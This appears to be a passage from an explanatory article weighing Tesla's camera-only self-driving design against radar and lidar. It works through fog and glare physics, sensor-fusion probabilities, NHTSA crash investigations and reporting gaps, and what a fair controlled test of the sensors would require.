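The difference between measuring and inferring is large for speed. Radar measures speed using the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when it bounces off something approaching. For a relative speed v and a wavelength λ, the change is 2v/λ. A car radar has a wavelength of about 3.9 millimetres, so a closing speed of 20 metres per second shifts the frequency by about 10,000 cycles per second, which radar can detect in a fraction of a second.

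A camera has to work out the same speed from how fast the other car's image grows. If each pixel covers half a thousandth of a radian, a car 1.8 metres wide and 100 metres away is 36 pixels wide. After a tenth of a second at the same closing speed, it is 36.7 pixels wide. The software has to detect a change of less than one pixel, and glare or fog blurs the edges it measures.

Fog weakens light exponentially. Under a common definition, visibility V is the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast, so the contrast left at a distance d is about e^(−3d/V). Lidar light has to cross the fog twice, and fog scatters it about as strongly as visible light, so the surviving share of the pulse is about e^(−6d/V). For a visibility of 100 metres:

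| Distance to the object | Contrast left for a camera | Share of a lidar pulse that fog leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 25 metres | 47% | 22% |
| 50 metres | 22% | 5% |
| 100 metres | 5% | 0.25% |
| 150 metres | 1.1% | 0.01% |

These are calculations, not test results, and they don't give the range of either sensor, because lidar can detect very weak returns and software can enhance a low-contrast picture. They do show that lidar helps little in dense fog. Radar works much better because its waves are hundreds of times longer than a fog droplet is wide and pass through fog almost unaffected.

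Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so they work as well at night as by day, whereas a camera at night depends on headlights and street lamps. According to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, Musk has acknowledged that Tesla's cameras do not work optimally in the dark, particularly for spotting small animals. Low sun can saturate a camera but does not affect radar. It also adds noise to a lidar's detector, though filters that admit only the laser's wavelength remove most of that noise.

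None of the three can reliably see through an opaque object such as the SUV in Santa Monica.

### The case for cameras alone

The case for Tesla's choice begins with the fact that people drive by sight. Roads, signs and brake lights are designed for eyes, and of the three sensors, only a camera can read them. Any automated car therefore needs excellent vision software, and the question is then how much radar and lidar add.

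Radar and lidar also add to the cost of every car. If a radar and its wiring added $200, fitting it to 3.2 million cars would cost $640 million. That would be worth paying if the radar removed a one-in-1,000 chance, over each car's lifetime, of a crash that costs $200,000, but not if it reduced the risk by much less. A higher price may also mean that fewer people buy the system. That would reduce safety only if people drive more safely with the system than without it, which is still in dispute.

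A cheap system can also collect more driving data. Tesla had 1.7 million paying FSD customers in December 2026, according to *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (Teslarati, 2026). A fleet of that size encounters rare situations that a few thousand robotaxis might never meet. Its recordings can also supply some of the missing labels. If glare hides a car ahead for two seconds and the car then reappears, software can go back and mark where it must have been.

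But the worst cases are harder to find in such recordings. According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, Tesla receives no data from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's communications. Collecting more camera footage also can't reveal an obstacle that doesn't appear in any image.

Musk's main technical argument is that ordinary radar makes the car less safe because it lowers the signal-to-noise ratio. He made it in private messages that the editor of Electrek later published. He conceded there that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available. It also reports that Tesla engineers tried to talk Musk out of removing radar and warned that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

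### When the sensors disagree

Musk's argument about ordinary radar is stronger than his critics allow. Radar reflects from bridges, signs and metal plates as well as cars. Suppose there is a stopped car on one stretch of road in 10,000, radar detects it 95% of the time, and the camera software never reports a car that isn't there. Ordinary radar gives a false return on 1% of stretches and high-resolution radar on 0.01%. When the radar reports an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the probability that a car is really there is:

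| Radar | Camera in clear air (misses 2% of cars) | Camera in glare (misses 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02% | 0.75% |
| High-resolution | 1.9% | 43% |

With ordinary radar in clear air, a car that braked at every such report would brake needlessly more than 5,000 times for each real obstacle. Sudden braking on a motorway can cause a crash, so it may be better to ignore the radar. With high-resolution radar in glare, however, the chance of a stopped car is 43%, which justifies braking. The camera alone would have given no reason to brake.

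The table also shows that the controller has to know whether the camera is impaired. With high-resolution radar, the same disagreement means a risk of 1.9% in clear air and 43% in glare. A fused system therefore needs a degradation detector too, but it can have a better one by comparing its sensors. Suppose glare bad enough to blind the camera is present 0.1% of the time. Each moving car that radar tracks and the camera misses multiplies the odds of glare by 0.80 ÷ 0.02 = 40. After three such cars, the probability of glare is 98.5% if the misses are otherwise independent. On an empty road the system has no cars to use for this comparison, though lidar may still detect fog from droplet echoes.

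Extra cameras that face the same way would help much less than radar, because they share the same sun.

In theory, another sensor can't make the best possible controller worse, because the controller can always ignore it. Radar can therefore reduce safety only through the way the software uses it, or by taking money and engineering time from something more useful. Whether to fix the sensor fusion or remove the radar depends on how good radar is at the time, so a decision that was reasonable in 2021 may not be reasonable now.

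Sterling Anderson, who led Tesla's Autopilot programme and is now chief product officer at General Motors, argues that removing radar was never technically justified. Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk* summarises an October 2026 interview in which he says that radar measures speed directly and works when fog, sun or dust degrades cameras. General Motors is preparing a system with cameras, radar and lidar for 2028, so Anderson, like Musk, is defending his own company's design.

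### Radar did not prevent the earlier crashes

Cars with radar have also failed to stop for vehicles ahead. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating Teslas that had hit stopped emergency vehicles while using Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the investigation began with 11 crashes and covered about 765,000 Teslas. Tesla had started leaving out radar only three months earlier, so most of those cars must have been built with it.

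Low-resolution radar can pick out a moving car by its speed, but it has difficulty distinguishing a stopped one from the signs and barriers around it because they all have the same speed relative to the radar. Software that discards stationary returns to avoid false braking may therefore also discard a stopped fire engine. High-resolution radar reduces the problem by separating objects in height and direction.

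Extra sensors also don't help if the software misinterprets their data, as the Cruise car's software did in San Francisco when a camera captured the pedestrian's legs.

### Nine crashes and no denominator

The crash figures can't be used to settle the argument either, because nobody has published how far FSD has driven in fog, glare or dust. Nine crashes would be alarming over a million such miles but a very good record over a billion. Even if the mileage were known, the crash rate would be uncertain, because chance makes a count of nine consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about 4 to 17 crashes over that distance.

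The count may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all the relevant crashes, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) notes that Tesla submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes.

The number of FSD crashes also depends on how they are defined. NHTSA's July request counts any crash in which FSD was engaged at some point in the last 15 seconds. Lawmakers' questions to the agency, published by Senator Markey's office, concern Tesla's use of a five-second window. If a driver notices the fog, takes over and hits something eight seconds later, the crash counts under NHTSA's definition but may not count under Tesla's.

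Comparing Tesla's crash rate with Waymo's would mix the effect of the sensors with that of supervision, because drivers can correct FSD's errors, while Waymo's cars have no driver. If drivers catch 95% of FSD's dangerous errors, nine crashes correspond to 180 errors, and if they catch 99%, to 900. But drivers who rarely have to intervene stop paying attention, so supervision may prevent fewer crashes as the system improves. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked police car on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active.

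The fleets also drive on different roads and in different weather. An operator can take robotaxis off the road when fog arrives, and a cautious Tesla owner can switch FSD off. Either choice removes difficult miles from the record. The companies also use different software and maps, so a difference in crash rates would be weak evidence about the effect of radar or lidar.

Comparing successive versions of FSD has a similar flaw. In release notes reported in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions and says the new version monitors drivers less strictly in its faster driving modes. If crashes rise or fall afterwards, the change could come from the software, the drivers or both.

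### What a fair test would need

A fair test would change only the sensors. Engineers could fit radar and lidar to a sample of Teslas, let FSD drive with its cameras as usual, and record the radar and lidar data without using it. They could then replay each drive through a camera-only system and one that combines cameras, radar and lidar, so that both are tested on the same roads, weather and traffic. For each system, they could count how many vehicles it missed, measure how early it detected the rest, and count how often it would have braked unnecessarily.

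Replaying a recorded drive is a valid way to compare the camera-only system with the one that adds radar and lidar only until the two would act differently, because each action changes the later images. Staged trials on a closed track, with a dummy car and fog of measured density, can test what happens after that point. They can also repeat the same approach many times with each set of sensors, which is not possible on a public road.

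Crashes are too rare to be the main measure of whether radar helps. Suppose two groups of cars, one with radar and one without, cover equal distances in poor visibility, and radar halves the crash rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need to run until there were about 49 crashes without radar and 25 with it, eight times as many as NHTSA has counted. Counting missed vehicles, late alerts and driver interventions would give an answer much sooner and with less harm.

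NHTSA has asked Tesla for some of these data, including the detector's counts of correct and false alarms and the times of alerts before each crash. It has also asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage by visibility, which is needed to turn the nine crashes into a crash rate. Tesla could estimate that mileage by matching its driving logs with weather records and the position of the sun.

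Outside researchers may not see even the data that NHTSA obtains. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled that Tesla's hardware and software versions and its descriptions of crashes are confidential, according to *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026). The judge was not convinced that releasing data on the conditions in which the system is meant to operate would do similar harm. Without the software version, a researcher can't tell whether a crash happened before or after an update to the detector.
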